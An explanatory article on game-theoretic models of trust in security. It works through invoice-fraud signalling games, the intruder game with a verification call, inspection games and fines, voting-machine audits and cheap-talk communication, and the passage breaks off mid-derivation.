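# Trust as a Strategic Game in Security: Deciding Whether to Believe Information That an Adversary May Control

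## What makes trust a game and not only an estimate?

The game theory of trust in security is the study of when to act on information that an adversary may control. The information might be an email, a sensor reading or a command to a machine. The recipient cannot see directly where it came from, and if an adversary sent it, they chose the content with the recipient's reaction in mind. Economists built early mathematical models of communication between parties with different interests, and network security engineers began adopting the approach in the 2000s. The models share a small vocabulary, which an ordinary invoice fraud can introduce.

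An accounts clerk receives an email that appears to come from a longtime supplier, saying it has changed banks and wants future payments sent to a new account. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* describes fake vendor emails with this story as a common scam. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. In one of those cases, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million on fraudulent instructions. The receiving bank had already frozen the account over an earlier fraud and asked whether the instructions were valid, so the sending bank was able to recall the money.

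The clerk can't work out from these totals how likely it is that this particular email is false. The clerk would also need the number of genuine changes of bank details, which nobody reports to the FBI.

In game theory terms, the clerk is the receiver and whoever wrote the email is the sender. The sender's type is a fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not, here whether the sender is the honest supplier or an attacker. The payoffs are what each outcome is worth to each player. The clerk's prior is the probability they assign to each type before reading the email, and their posterior is the probability they assign after reading it. Trusting the email means acting as if it were true, in this case by changing the account number and paying.

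### A source that does not react

Suppose first that false messages arise by accident, the way a worn sensor sends bad readings. A worn sensor has no stake in what the receiver does, so the decision is an ordinary bet. Let G be the gain from acting on a true message and L the loss from acting on a false one, both measured against the result of ignoring the message. If the message is true with probability q, acting on it has an expected payoff of

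qG − (1 − q)L

and ignoring it has a payoff of zero. Acting is therefore better whenever

q > L/(G + L).

If acting on a true request gains G = 1 and acting on a false one loses L = 4, the clerk should act only when q, the probability that the request is true, exceeds 0.8. At q = 0.9 the clerk gains half a unit on average by acting, and at q = 0.7 the clerk loses half a unit. The threshold is probably much higher for real invoices. If prompt payment saves a $1,000 late charge and paying a false request costs $123,000, the clerk should act only when q exceeds about 99.2 percent.

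The clerk can get q from Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into a posterior by comparing how often each type would send the message. Take 1,000 emails about invoices. (The figures are invented to give round numbers, and suppliers surely change banks less often than this.) An attacker controls the source of 40 of them, so the compromise probability p is 0.04. Of the 960 honest emails, a tenth announce a genuine change of bank, which makes 96. The attackers have so far asked for a change in a quarter of their emails, which makes 10 false requests. Writing h for the honest rate of requests and a for the attackers' rate, the posterior probability that a request is honest is

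(1 − p)h / [(1 − p)h + pa] = 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.010) ≈ 0.91.

The prior probability that a sender was honest was 0.96. A request for a change lowers that probability, because attackers make such requests more often than suppliers do. It is still above the threshold of 0.8, so by this rule the clerk should act on every request. Over the 1,000 emails, the company would gain 96 units and lose 40.

### A source that does

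The figure of 10 false requests, however, reflects how the company used to respond. Suppose it used to refuse nearly every change of bank details that came by email. An attacker inside a supplier's mailbox had little to gain by asking for one, and mostly used the access for something else. Once the company adopts the threshold rule and starts to act on every request, an attacker who hears of the change, or discovers it by trying once, has more to gain from sending false requests.

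| Share of attackers' emails that ask for a change | False requests | Genuine requests | Probability that a request is true | Company's total if it acts on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 96 | 1.00 | +96 |
| 25% | 10 | 96 | 0.91 | +56 |
| 60% | 24 | 96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100% | 40 | 96 | 0.71 | −64 |

The company moves from the second row to the last, and a policy with an expected gain of 56 loses 64. The 0.91 estimate accurately described emails sent while the company was refusing them, but the company used it to justify a policy under which it stopped being true. The probability that an email is true depends on what the receiver does with such emails, so more data from the old policy would not have corrected the estimate. Gueye's Berkeley thesis, *A Game Theoretical Approach to Communication Security*, describes the remedy as designing for an attacker who anticipates the defence, and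 calls this the "second-guessing" element.

To do that, the clerk also needs to know the attacker's payoffs. In this example, the attacker gains 4 if the clerk believes a false request and loses 1 if the clerk refuses it, because a refused request tends to expose the intrusion and end the attacker's access to the mailbox. The attacker gains 0 by staying quiet.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the clerk trusts every request, the attacker's best response is to ask every time. The clerk's best response is then to refuse every request, and the attacker's is then to stop asking. But if only genuine suppliers ask, the clerk should trust every request, and the attacker should go back to asking every time.

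A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices ("always" or "never") is an equilibrium here, but there is one in mixed strategies, where a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. The attacker asks for a change in 60 percent of the emails it controls. Exactly 0.8 of all requests are then true, so the clerk does equally well by acting or refusing. The clerk acts on one request in five, so a false request earns the attacker 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as staying quiet.

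The clerk's one-in-five rate depends on the attacker's gains and losses, not the clerk's own, because in equilibrium it must keep the attacker indifferent. If the attacker lost 4 instead of 1 when exposed, the clerk could act on half of all requests, with no change in how many of them are false. Although four out of five requests are true, acting on them earns the company nothing on average, because it loses as much on the 24 false ones as it gains on the 96 genuine ones.

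The company could do better by committing to a policy first. If attackers know it will act on only 19 percent of requests, a false request loses them 0.05 on average, so they stop, and the company collects about 18 units from genuine changes. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower observes and responds. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, note that security models often cast the defender as the leader, assuming that attackers watch defences and react. The commitment is hard to keep because once attackers have stopped, every request is genuine, and the clerk will be tempted to act on all of them.

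The attacker's loss from exposure matters a good deal. If the attacker lost nothing when a request was refused, it would gain exactly what the company lost to fraud, and the game would be zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's equal loss. In a zero-sum game, a player can find an equilibrium strategy by choosing the one with the best worst-case result. If the clerk acts on a share t of requests, the worst case is an attacker who always asks, and the company's total is −64t. The clerk can guarantee at best a total of zero, by refusing every emailed change.

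This is a signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a message and an uninformed receiver, here the clerk, acts after seeing it. Its solution has to include what the receiver believes. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the beliefs and the other player's strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. The mixed solution above is such an equilibrium because the belief of 0.8 follows from the attacker's 60 percent, and the 60 percent is optimal given how the clerk acts on that belief.

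Bayes' rule gives no answer for messages that nobody sends. If neither suppliers nor attackers ever ask for payment in gold, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the clerk may hold any belief about a sender who does ask. This is one reason signalling games often have several equilibria.

### Strategic trust, trust scores and authentication

Strategic trust is a decision to trust based on what each possible sender has an incentive to send, and not only on the sender's past record. *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) models devices that take data from cloud services an attacker may have taken over, and describes strategic trust as "predictive rather than reactive." The paper favors this approach because a device and a service may deal with each other only once. The service then has no chance to build a reputation, and the device may have no way to enforce a promise, so the device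 has to consider what the service would gain by lying.

Much of security practice rests on trust scores. Ge and Zhu (2024), in *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, define a trust score as the probability that an entity is not adversarial. A system can set the initial score from credentials or past behaviour, then update it by Bayes' rule as new actions and security alerts come in. Ge and Zhu criticise existing models for treating trust as something outside the system to be estimated, when an adversary can forge it.

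The clerk's posterior is a trust score in this sense, so strategic trust uses the same formula but takes one input from a different source. Bayes' rule gives a score of 0.91 if the clerk uses the attackers' past rate of 25 percent, but 0.71 if the clerk uses 100 percent, which is the attackers' best response to a trusting clerk. Ge and Zhu's update has a term for each type's strategy, so it can use either rate. A score based on past conduct can also mislead when an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox, because the attacker inherits ten years of honest correspondence. Reputation has its own theory, which offers better arguments for relying on past conduct than this example suggests.

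NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as a process in which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belongs to an account. The process doesn't check whether that person is telling the truth. In email, for example, DKIM lets an organisation's mail server attach a digital signature to outgoing messages. According to Hansen, Siegel and colleagues (2010), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Development, Deployment, and Operations*, a valid signature shows that the use of the signing domain's name is authorised and that the signed content arrived unmodified. They state that it does not show that the content is true or that the signer is a good actor.

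This gap is the clerk's main problem. The FBI's public notice *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reports that criminals frequently carry out the fraud by taking over a legitimate email account. If an attacker sends mail from the supplier's real mailbox, the supplier's own server signs it as usual, and it will pass the check.

It would be a mistake to conclude that authentication is useless here, though. Suppose that 30 of the 40 hostile emails only forge the supplier's address and that signature checks remove all 30, leaving 10 from mailboxes under an attacker's control. Even if every one of those asks for a change of bank, 96 of 106 requests are true, which is 0.91 again. This is the same figure that the old record gave, but it is far sturdier. The first 0.91 held only while attackers chose to hold back. The second holds however often they lie, because it rests on a limit to how many emails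 they control. Authentication lowers p, and if p is low enough the clerk can trust every request against even the most aggressive attacker. The condition is that genuine requests bring in at least as much as false ones could cost:

(1 − p)hG ≥ pL

With the numbers used here, that means a compromise probability below about 2.4 percent. The probability the clerk faced was 4 percent, which is above that threshold, but it is now about 1 percent (10 of the remaining 970 emails), which is below it.

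The clerk can also check the message, an option that the models so far leave out. Wells Fargo advises calling the vendor on a number the company already has, never on one from the message itself. Such a call is a challenge, meaning a check that takes effort and uses a channel the attacker cannot alter. Calling a number from the email would not meet that condition, since the attacker may well be the one who answers.

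Philosophers often mean something else by trust. *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen, 2012) sorts philosophical accounts into three families, which treat trust as an assessment of risk, as an alternative to calculating risks, or as a moral expectation of the person one trusts. Annette Baier belongs to the third, at least in the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, where she says that trust can be betrayed but mere reliance can only be disappointed. On her view, a clerk who works out thresholds and monitors suppliers relies on them but doesn't trust them. That seems a fair point about the ordinary word, but the security models need only the first family, and their results don't depend on how the clerk feels about the supplier.

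### Where the models come from

This work grew out of the economic study of strategic communication, which Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu trace to a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Economists in this field ask how much information a sender can convey to a receiver who cannot verify it. In the clerk's game, an attacker wants the opposite of what the receiver wants, which is a greater conflict of interest than most economists had in mind.

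Engineers applied game theory to hostile communication before the internet was a concern (Tamer Başar published on radio jamming in 1983), but the literature on network security mostly dates from the 2000s, with early work on detecting intrusions. *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*, by Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013), sorts a selection of this literature into six categories. Much of the later work concerns deception by defenders, such as decoy computers that waste an intruder's time. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu cover 24 articles on defensive deception from 2008 to 2018. They deliberately leave out deception by attackers and the defences against it, which is the area the clerk's problem belongs to.

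*Security in Networks* (Gueye and Walrand, 2008) presents an early and very clean version of that problem, the intruder game, in which a receiver decides whether to believe a message that an intruder may have altered. It too uses a phishing email as an example, with a phone call to the bank as the challenge. The model assumes that both players know the probability that an intruder is present. The clerk doesn't know this probability, and a change from 2 to 4 percent can be enough to change how far the clerk should trust the email.

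## When should a receiver believe a message that may have been altered, and when should it check?

Gueye and Walrand reduce the clerk's problem to a single bit. Alice sends Bob a 0 or a 1. With probability p, an intruder, Trudy, is on the line, where she reads the bit and passes on either the same bit or the opposite one. Bob sees only the bit that arrives and has to decide which one Alice sent. Gueye's thesis, *A Game Theoretical Approach to Communication Security*, describes a scenario in which some components might be compromised, so p is the probability of compromise. Both players know p, how often Alice sends each bit, and what each mistake costs Bob.

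Cryptography would remove part of the problem, but encryption is not always practical, as Gueye (2011) notes in *Game theoretic modeling, analysis, and mitigation of security risks*. Encryption also does little to protect Bob if Trudy has taken over Alice's equipment.

For example, the bit could describe the state of a pump. Every day Alice's station reports 0 if the pump is healthy and 1 if it is faulty, and Bob either keeps it running or stops it. The two reports are equally common. Bob loses 2 if he stops a healthy pump and 8 if he runs a faulty one.

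### Trusting, ignoring and inverting

Bob's cost is C(x,z) when Alice sends x and he decides z, and it is zero when z = x. The two possible errors have costs A = C(0,1) = 2 and B = C(1,0) = 8. Alice sends 0 on a share π(0) of days and 1 on a share π(1). When Trudy is present, she turns a 0 into a 1 with probability f₀ and a 1 into a 0 with probability f₁.

If Bob believes every message, he pays only when Trudy has changed it. His average cost is

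T = p[π(0)f₀A + π(1)f₁B].

The receiver could instead ignore the messages and make the same decision every day. Always stopping the pump gives an expected loss of π(0)A, and always running it gives π(1)B. Gueye and Walrand label the bits so that π(0)A is the smaller of the two, so a receiver who ignores the messages does better by always deciding 1, which means stopping the pump.

Bob can also invert, deciding 1 when he receives 0 and 0 when he receives 1. He is then wrong exactly when the message was genuine, at a cost of

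π(0)A + π(1)B − T.

With the pump's numbers, ignoring costs 0.5 × 2 = 1. Trusting costs p(f₀ + 4f₁), which comes to 5p if Trudy always lies, and inverting costs 5 minus whatever trusting costs. Bob should trust even a Trudy who always lies as long as 5p is less than 1. In general the threshold is

r₁ = π(0)A / [π(0)A + π(1)B],

which here is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

At p = 0.1, Bob trusts every message and Trudy's best response is to lie whenever she can, so Bob loses 0.5. At p = 0.3, he would lose 1.5 by trusting an intruder who always lies, so he ignores the messages, stops the pump every day and loses 1. He also loses 1 at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, because his loss from ignoring the messages doesn't depend on Trudy. Since Bob can always ignore the messages, an intruder can make Alice's reports worthless but can't leave him worse off than if the reports had never existed.

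The threshold is never above one half, and it can be far below. If running a faulty pump cost 98 instead of 8, r₁ would fall to 0.02. Bob should then ignore a channel that is clean 97 percent of the time, because the precaution he would take instead costs him only 1 a day.

Above the threshold, Trudy has some freedom in how often she lies. Bob ignores her, so no single lie changes his decision, and she only has to lie often enough that he is right to keep ignoring her. At p = 0.3, that requires 0.3(f₀ + 4f₁) to be at least 1. Lying on two thirds of all days is enough, and so is altering every 1 while leaving every 0 alone. If she lied on only half of the days, Bob's loss from trusting her would be 0.75, and he would start trusting her again.

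When p is above 0.8, always lying is a mistake for Trudy. If she flipped every bit at p = 0.9, Bob's message would be wrong nine times in ten, and he could invert it and lose only 0.5. To keep her messages useless, she must sometimes tell the truth, lying at most about 89 percent of the time in this example.

### Adding a phone call

Now suppose Bob can challenge a message before acting on it by phoning the station on a line that Trudy cannot interfere with. He then learns what Alice sent. In Gueye and Walrand's version, the call costs him V if the message is genuine. If it is forged, he pays nothing and Trudy pays a fine. They set the fine equal to V for simplicity but note that punishments are typically larger, so let F be the fine. Let c₀ and c₁ be the probabilities that Bob checks a message of 0 and a message of 1.

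Suppose V = 0.5, F = 0.5 and p = 0.3. As in the clerk's game, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, so each player has to choose randomly between its options, at rates that make the other player's options equally good.

Start with Trudy. When Alice reports a fault, Trudy can change the 1 to a 0. If Bob doesn't check, she gains the 8 he loses, and if he does, she pays F. Her average gain is (1 − c₀)B − c₀F, against zero for leaving the bit alone. Setting that equal to zero gives

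c₀ = B/(B + F) = 8/8.5 ≈ 0.94.

The same reasoning for a 0 that she changes to a 1 gives

c₁ = A/(A + F) = 2/2.5 = 0.8.

Bob checks 94 percent of "healthy" reports and 80 percent of "faulty" ones. He checks "healthy" reports more often because a false one does more damage and so tempts Trudy more.

Bob's indifference fixes how often Trudy lies. When a 0 arrives, believing it is costly only if it is forged, and checking it is costly only if it is genuine. The two are equal when

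π(1)·p·f₁·B = π(0)(1 − p·f₀)V.

When a 1 arrives, the condition is

π(0)·p·f₀·A = π(1)(1 − p·f₁)V.

Trudy alters a 0 with overall probability u = p·f₀ and a 1 with overall probability v = p·f₁. With the pump's numbers, the conditions become 8v = 0.5(1 − u) and 2u = 0.5(1 − v), which give u = 5/21 and v = 1/21. Dividing these by p = 0.3 shows that Trudy alters about 79 percent of the 0s she sees and 16 percent of the 1s.

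Bob's average loss is now 0.5 × 8 × 1/21 + 0.5 × 2 × 5/21 = 9/21, or about 0.43, down from 1 without the phone. Trudy gains nothing on average from any lie she tells. Only about 0.06 of Bob's loss comes from lies he believes. The other 0.37 comes from calls that find nothing wrong.

Gueye and Walrand's table gives strategies that do not match this derivation, and it appears to contain several misprints. For the case where the cost of checking is low, it swaps Trudy's two flipping probabilities and omits a division by p. The printed probabilities can't be an equilibrium, because Bob would strictly prefer to check every 0 and no 1s. Where Bob checks only 0s, the printed formula for γ, the probability that Trudy flips a 1, has A where V belongs. Where he never checks, the table has Trudy altering nothing, although the cost given in the text assumes that she alters everything. The printed formula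 for Bob's cost in the low-cost case also seems to lack a factor of V, and would give 0.35 instead of 0.43. These discrepancies do not affect the paper's argument.

The equilibrium changes at lower values of p. Below about 0.06, Trudy is so rare that Bob never calls, and she lies every time. Between 0.06 and 0.24, he checks some of the 0s but believes every 1, so she alters every 0 she sees and some of the 1s. Above 0.24, he checks both 0s and 1s.

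| p | Bob's cost without a phone | Bob's cost with a phone | Trudy's average gain when present (with a phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 |

An intruder does best where people think intruders are rare. Bob's loss stops rising once p passes 0.24, because Trudy alters a smaller share of messages per visit as she visits more often. At p = 0.6 she visits twice as often as at p = 0.3 but alters half the share of messages per visit, so the total number altered is the same.

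The benefit of calling also depends on V, the loss Bob takes by making the call. At p = 0.3, the benefit shrinks as V rises and is gone by V = 2, which equals what he loses by stopping a healthy pump. At that point, Bob does at least as well by stopping the pump without calling.

Gueye and Walrand conclude that "perfect" communication over an insecure channel is possible when challenging a message takes few resources. By "perfect" they mean that the attacker has no incentive to attack, which is a generous use of the word, since Trudy still alters one message in seven at p = 0.3. She expects the same payoff whether or not she alters a message, but the equilibrium holds only if she keeps altering some, because Bob would stop calling to check if she stopped.

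### Why a bigger fine may not help

Bob's checking rate is as high as 94 percent because the fine, F, is so small. If F were 20, the formulas above would give c₀ = 8/28 and c₁ = 2/22, so Bob would check 29 percent of the 0s and 9 percent of the 1s.

As with the clerk, the larger fine does not change how often Trudy lies, because F does not appear in Bob's indifference conditions. Bob still loses 0.43 and Trudy still gains nothing, but about 0.08 of Bob's loss now comes from calls and about 0.35 from lies he believes. With the small fine, he believes one false message in every 40 he receives, and with the large fine, he believes one in every eight.

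*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who verifies that another party keeps to certain rules, usually with the resources to check only some of the time. Here Bob is the inspector, and altering a message is the violation. Game theorists began serious work on these games in the early 1960s for the US arms control agency. In the simplest version, violators break the rule with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch, and inspectors inspect with a probability equal to the gain from a violation divided by the penalty. A larger penalty therefore makes inspections less frequent but doesn't change how often violators break the rule. This is a well-known puzzle, and the political scientist George Tsebelis titled a 1990 paper on it *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

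Whether this holds depends partly on who receives the fine. In Avenhaus's example of Munich's public transport, ticket inspectors collect the fines themselves. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket then equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. A bigger fine therefore does reduce fare dodging, because it makes inspecting more worthwhile. Trudy's fine would work the same way if it went to Bob and exceeded the cost of his call.

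People don't follow the simple model closely either. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play an inspection game in a Leipzig laboratory, where they could steal real money from each other. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty for getting caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Theory predicted that players would steal half of the time under either penalty, and that inspections would fall from 83 percent to 20 percent under the higher one. The higher penalty reduced both theft and inspections, but inspectors cut back less than they should have, and thieves were more cautious than they needed to be. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also found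 in an experiment that fines deter violations, but standard theory predicts this in their setting.

There may be an explanation that does not involve mistakes in reasoning. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate groups of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In an infinite population, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In a finite one, chance eventually leads to a state where everyone behaves alike. That state is more likely to be crime-free when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from the crime, and least likely to be when they are in between. When inspectors are extremely scarce, however, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and a population in which crime starts out rare ends up with only criminals. Because the simulated people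 imitate one another, the results are probably a better guide to a crowd of small-time fraudsters than to one careful intruder.

To be safe, Bob shouldn't count on a large fine to reduce lying if he adjusts his checking to it. The fine is useful in another way, but only if he stops adjusting.

### Committing to a rate of checks

Like the clerk, Bob can stop the lies by committing to check slightly more often than the rates that leave Trudy indifferent between lying and not lying. His only remaining loss comes from calls about genuine messages.

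| | Fine of 0.5 | Fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 0s and 1s that Bob checks | 94% and 80% | 29% and 9% |
| Bob's cost if he does not commit | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bob's cost if he commits to slightly more | 0.44 | 0.09 |

With a small fine, commitment gains the receiver nothing, since he has to call about nearly everything anyway. With a large fine, commitment cuts his cost by more than three quarters. In this game, a large fine helps the receiver only if he can commit.

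Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider this kind of leadership a natural fit for such games. Avenhaus gives an example from arms control, where inspections sometimes raise false alarms that harm everyone. If a state were certain to comply, its inspectors would prefer not to inspect, and the state would then have a reason to cheat. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium when both sides choose at the same time. It becomes an equilibrium if the inspectors always inspect and credibly announce how sensitive their tests will be.

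A voter using an electronic voting machine faces a problem closer to Bob's. The machine encrypts the ballot, and the voter cannot tell by looking whether it encrypted the right name. In the Benaloh challenge, the machine must commit to an encrypted ballot before the voter chooses whether to cast it or have it opened to check it. Opening a ballot spoils it, so the voter has to start again. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague had argued that no simple auditing rule was rational for voters, so the authorities could not recommend one.

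Jamroga (2023) disagrees in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* and proposes allowing at most one audit per voter. In his example, a voter gains 2 if the vote goes through as intended, loses 3 if the machine changes it, and loses 1 for an audit. The attacker who rigged the machine gains 1 from a changed vote and loses 4 if caught. In the Nash equilibrium, the voter audits one time in six and the attacker alters the first ballot three times in four. The voter then loses 7/4 on average (Jamroga prints 7/6, but his terms add up to 7/4), which is worse than not voting. But if the voter commits to auditing slightly more often than one time in six, the attacker does best to have the first ballot encrypted honestly and to cheat only after an audit, when the voter can't check again. The voter's average payoff then rises to just under 1.

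Almost the same rate of auditing produces a loss in one case and a gain in the other because the machine responds differently. Jamroga argues that commitment is the more realistic assumption, since an attacker can study how often voters audit but voters cannot study how often the machine cheats. He advises voters to audit at a fixed and fairly low rate rather than try to adapt to the attacker. The evidence he cites suggests that few voters audit and even fewer do so correctly, so the actual rate may well be below the one he recommends.

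Bob will be tempted to stop calling to check once the lies stop, just as the clerk was tempted to trust every request. Keeping his word is easier if he doesn't choose which messages to check, for instance if software picks them at random.

*Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* finds that incentives can still have counter-intuitive effects when the inspector moves first. One possible reason is that an inspector paid for each violation it catches may prefer to announce an inspection rate slightly too low to deter anyone.

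Checks also have to be unpredictable to the person who might be caught. Munich's fare inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost, although in equilibrium the fines should have covered all of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of when and how often different passengers travel. An intruder who knows that Bob never phones to check on Friday afternoons has the same advantage.

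### What the result assumes

The whole scheme rests on a telephone line that Trudy can't touch. Suppose that when she is present, there is a chance m that she also controls the line and confirms her own lie. Even if Bob checks every 0, a false one gains her mB − (1 − m)F on average. That is negative only if

m < F/(B + F).

With a fine of 0.5, the limit is about 6 percent. If Trudy can answer the phone more often than that, checking cannot deter her from hiding faults. With a fine of 20, the limit is about 71 percent, so a heavy fine can make up for a fairly poor channel. Avenhaus has the same formula for arms inspections that sometimes miss a violation, with the sanction in place of F and the gain from undetected cheating in place of B. Instead of a call like Bob's, *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies a test that arrives with every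 message and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

The fine also has to be enforceable. Jamroga expects the penalty for a rigged voting machine to be far larger than the gain from one changed vote, since a single detected fraud could lead to an audit of every machine and perhaps an arrest, though he admits that this needs better support. But an anonymous attacker in another country may lose only access to one mailbox. If F is zero, the formula for c₀ gives 1, so Bob has to check everything. Doing so still protects him, and he loses at most 0.5 per message, but it doesn't deter anyone.

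The most doubtful assumption is that a check costs Bob nothing when it finds a forgery. Gueye and Walrand describe the punishment as recovering the cost of the test, which amounts to Trudy paying for the call, and fraudsters do not usually do that. If every check costs Bob 0.5, even when it finds a forgery, his cost at p = 0.3 rises only from 0.43 to 0.49. But checking a 1 is no longer worth his while, so Trudy can alter every 0 she sees, and her average gain each time she is present rises from 0 to 1. Her gain returns to zero only when p exceeds about 0.32. Beyond that point Bob's cost is 0.5, the same as if he phoned about every message, so checking only some of them saves him nothing unless he can commit.

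Bob is also supposed to know p, which depends on how often attackers take over systems without anyone noticing. Without a phone, misjudging p in either direction can increase his losses. If he believes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, he trusts messages he should ignore and loses up to 1.5 instead of 1. If he believes it is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, he ignores messages he should trust and loses 1 instead of 0.5.

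A receiver with a phone doesn't need to know p. Suppose he checks about 94 percent of 0s and 80 percent of 1s. Each call costs 0.5, so a genuine 0 costs him about 0.47 on average. He accepts about 6 percent of forged 0s and loses 8 on each, so a forged 0 also costs him about 0.47 on average. For a 1, both figures are 0.40. His average loss per message therefore never exceeds about 0.47, however common intruders are and whatever they do. This limit depends on the refund for detected forgeries, but without the refund he can still guarantee a loss of no more than 0.5 by checking everything. I think this guarantee is worth more than the equilibrium to a receiver who has no idea how likely an intruder is.

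The exact rates are 16 in 17 and 4 in 5, and Bob can work them out from his own costs alone. The lower rates that go with a heavy fine require him to know what Trudy stands to gain and lose. Jamroga calls it dubious to assume that a voter knows how much the adversary values each outcome, and Gueye lists as one of the field's open issues that its cost models are "not based on solid ground." If Bob sets his rate for a fine of 20 but Trudy fears a loss of only 5, he will check 29 percent of the 0s when he needs to check 62 percent, and she will alter every 1 she sees.

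Gueye also asks how to interpret a mixed strategy, since few people decide at random whether to make a phone call. One answer, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is that Bob need not randomise. If calling is more trouble on some days than on others, and Bob calls whenever it is easy, his behaviour looks random to anyone who can't see how busy he is. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models this kind of uncertainty with many receivers, each of whom knows how much trouble inspecting would be, while the sender does not. That sender is trying to persuade an audience rather than intruding on a line, but like Trudy, it doesn't know who will check.

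## Can a message from a sender with opposed interests carry information?

Bob's telephone gives Trudy a reason to hold back, but many receivers have nothing like it. A customer of a hosting company can't inspect its servers, and a manager who hears from a hired security firm that a flaw is severe may be unable to judge the claim. They have only the message and some idea of what the sender wants.

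The clerk's game was a signalling game. In such games, each player's payoff can depend on the sender's type, the message and the receiver's action.

Wolitzky (2024) sorts the equilibria into three kinds in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory. In a pooling equilibrium, every type of sender sends the same message, so the receiver learns nothing and acts on its prior beliefs. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the sender's type. All other equilibria are partly separating, like the one in the clerk's game, where a request to change banks makes it less likely that the sender is honest but leaves the clerk uncertain.

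### A sender who gains from every mistake

Suppose that messages are cheap talk, meaning that any type of sender can send any message and the choice of message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. Suppose also that the sender always does better when the receiver mistakes one type for another. Then no equilibrium fully reveals the sender's type. If each type sent a different message, the receiver would infer the type and choose the best response to it. But any type could then gain by sending another type's message, so these strategies are not an equilibrium.

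In symbols, let a(θ) be the receiver's best action against type θ, and let u(a, θ) be the sender's payoff. Full revelation requires

u(a(θ), θ) ≥ u(a(θ′), θ) for every pair of types θ and θ′,

and this sender violates the condition for every pair.

A partly revealing message is no help either if the game is zero-sum. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4* that every equilibrium then gives both players the same payoffs as "babbling", where the messages don't depend on the type and the receiver ignores them. Like Bob, the receiver can always ignore the messages, so never does worse than under babbling. The sender can send the same message whatever the type, so the receiver never does better.

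The emails the clerk receives are worth reading only because some come from honest suppliers, who behave the same way whatever the clerk does. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) makes the same kind of assumption with the roles reversed. It fixes the behaviour of a network's normal computers in advance and works out what share of decoys the defender should add, which sets the attacker's prior belief that any given computer is a decoy.

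A receiver may do well to act on most messages, even from a purely hostile sender. *A Framework for Modeling Decision Making and Deception with Semantic Information* (Griffin and Moore, 2012) gives an example in which the receiver gains 10 by acting on a true statement and loses 100 by rejecting it, but loses 10 by acting on a lie and gains 5 by rejecting it. Against a sender who wants the receiver to do as badly as possible, the receiver should act on the statement 84 percent of the time, although the sender tells the truth only 12 percent of the time. Compared with rejecting, acting gains 110 if the statement is true and loses 15 if it is false, so by the clerk's threshold rule, acting is at least as good as rejecting when the probability of truth is 15/125, or 0.12, or higher.

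The babbling result depends on payoffs being exact opposites, and Wolitzky points out that it does not extend to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) study cyber deterrence, where a defender can signal how well it could retaliate. Attacker and defender are opponents, but their payoffs are not exact opposites, because retaliation hurts both. Welburn and colleagues find partly separating equilibria in which noisy signals make an attack less likely and leave the defender better off. Under some conditions, the defender also gains from signals that make an attack more likely.

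### A sender who only wants to exaggerate

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly conflict. For example, a security firm has found a flaw whose severity θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its client wants to spend an amount a that matches the severity, and loses (θ − a)² if it spends more or less. The firm wants the client to spend a little more, θ + b, and loses (θ + b − a)², where b is the firm's bias.

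Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the client took precise figures at face value, a firm that found a severity of 0.3 would report 0.4. The client would learn to subtract 0.1, the firm would start adding 0.2, and the figures would soon carry no information. A vague report can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

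With two intervals divided at x, the client spends x/2 after a report of "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high", the midpoint of each interval. A firm whose flaw lies exactly at x must find the two equally good, so the spending it wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

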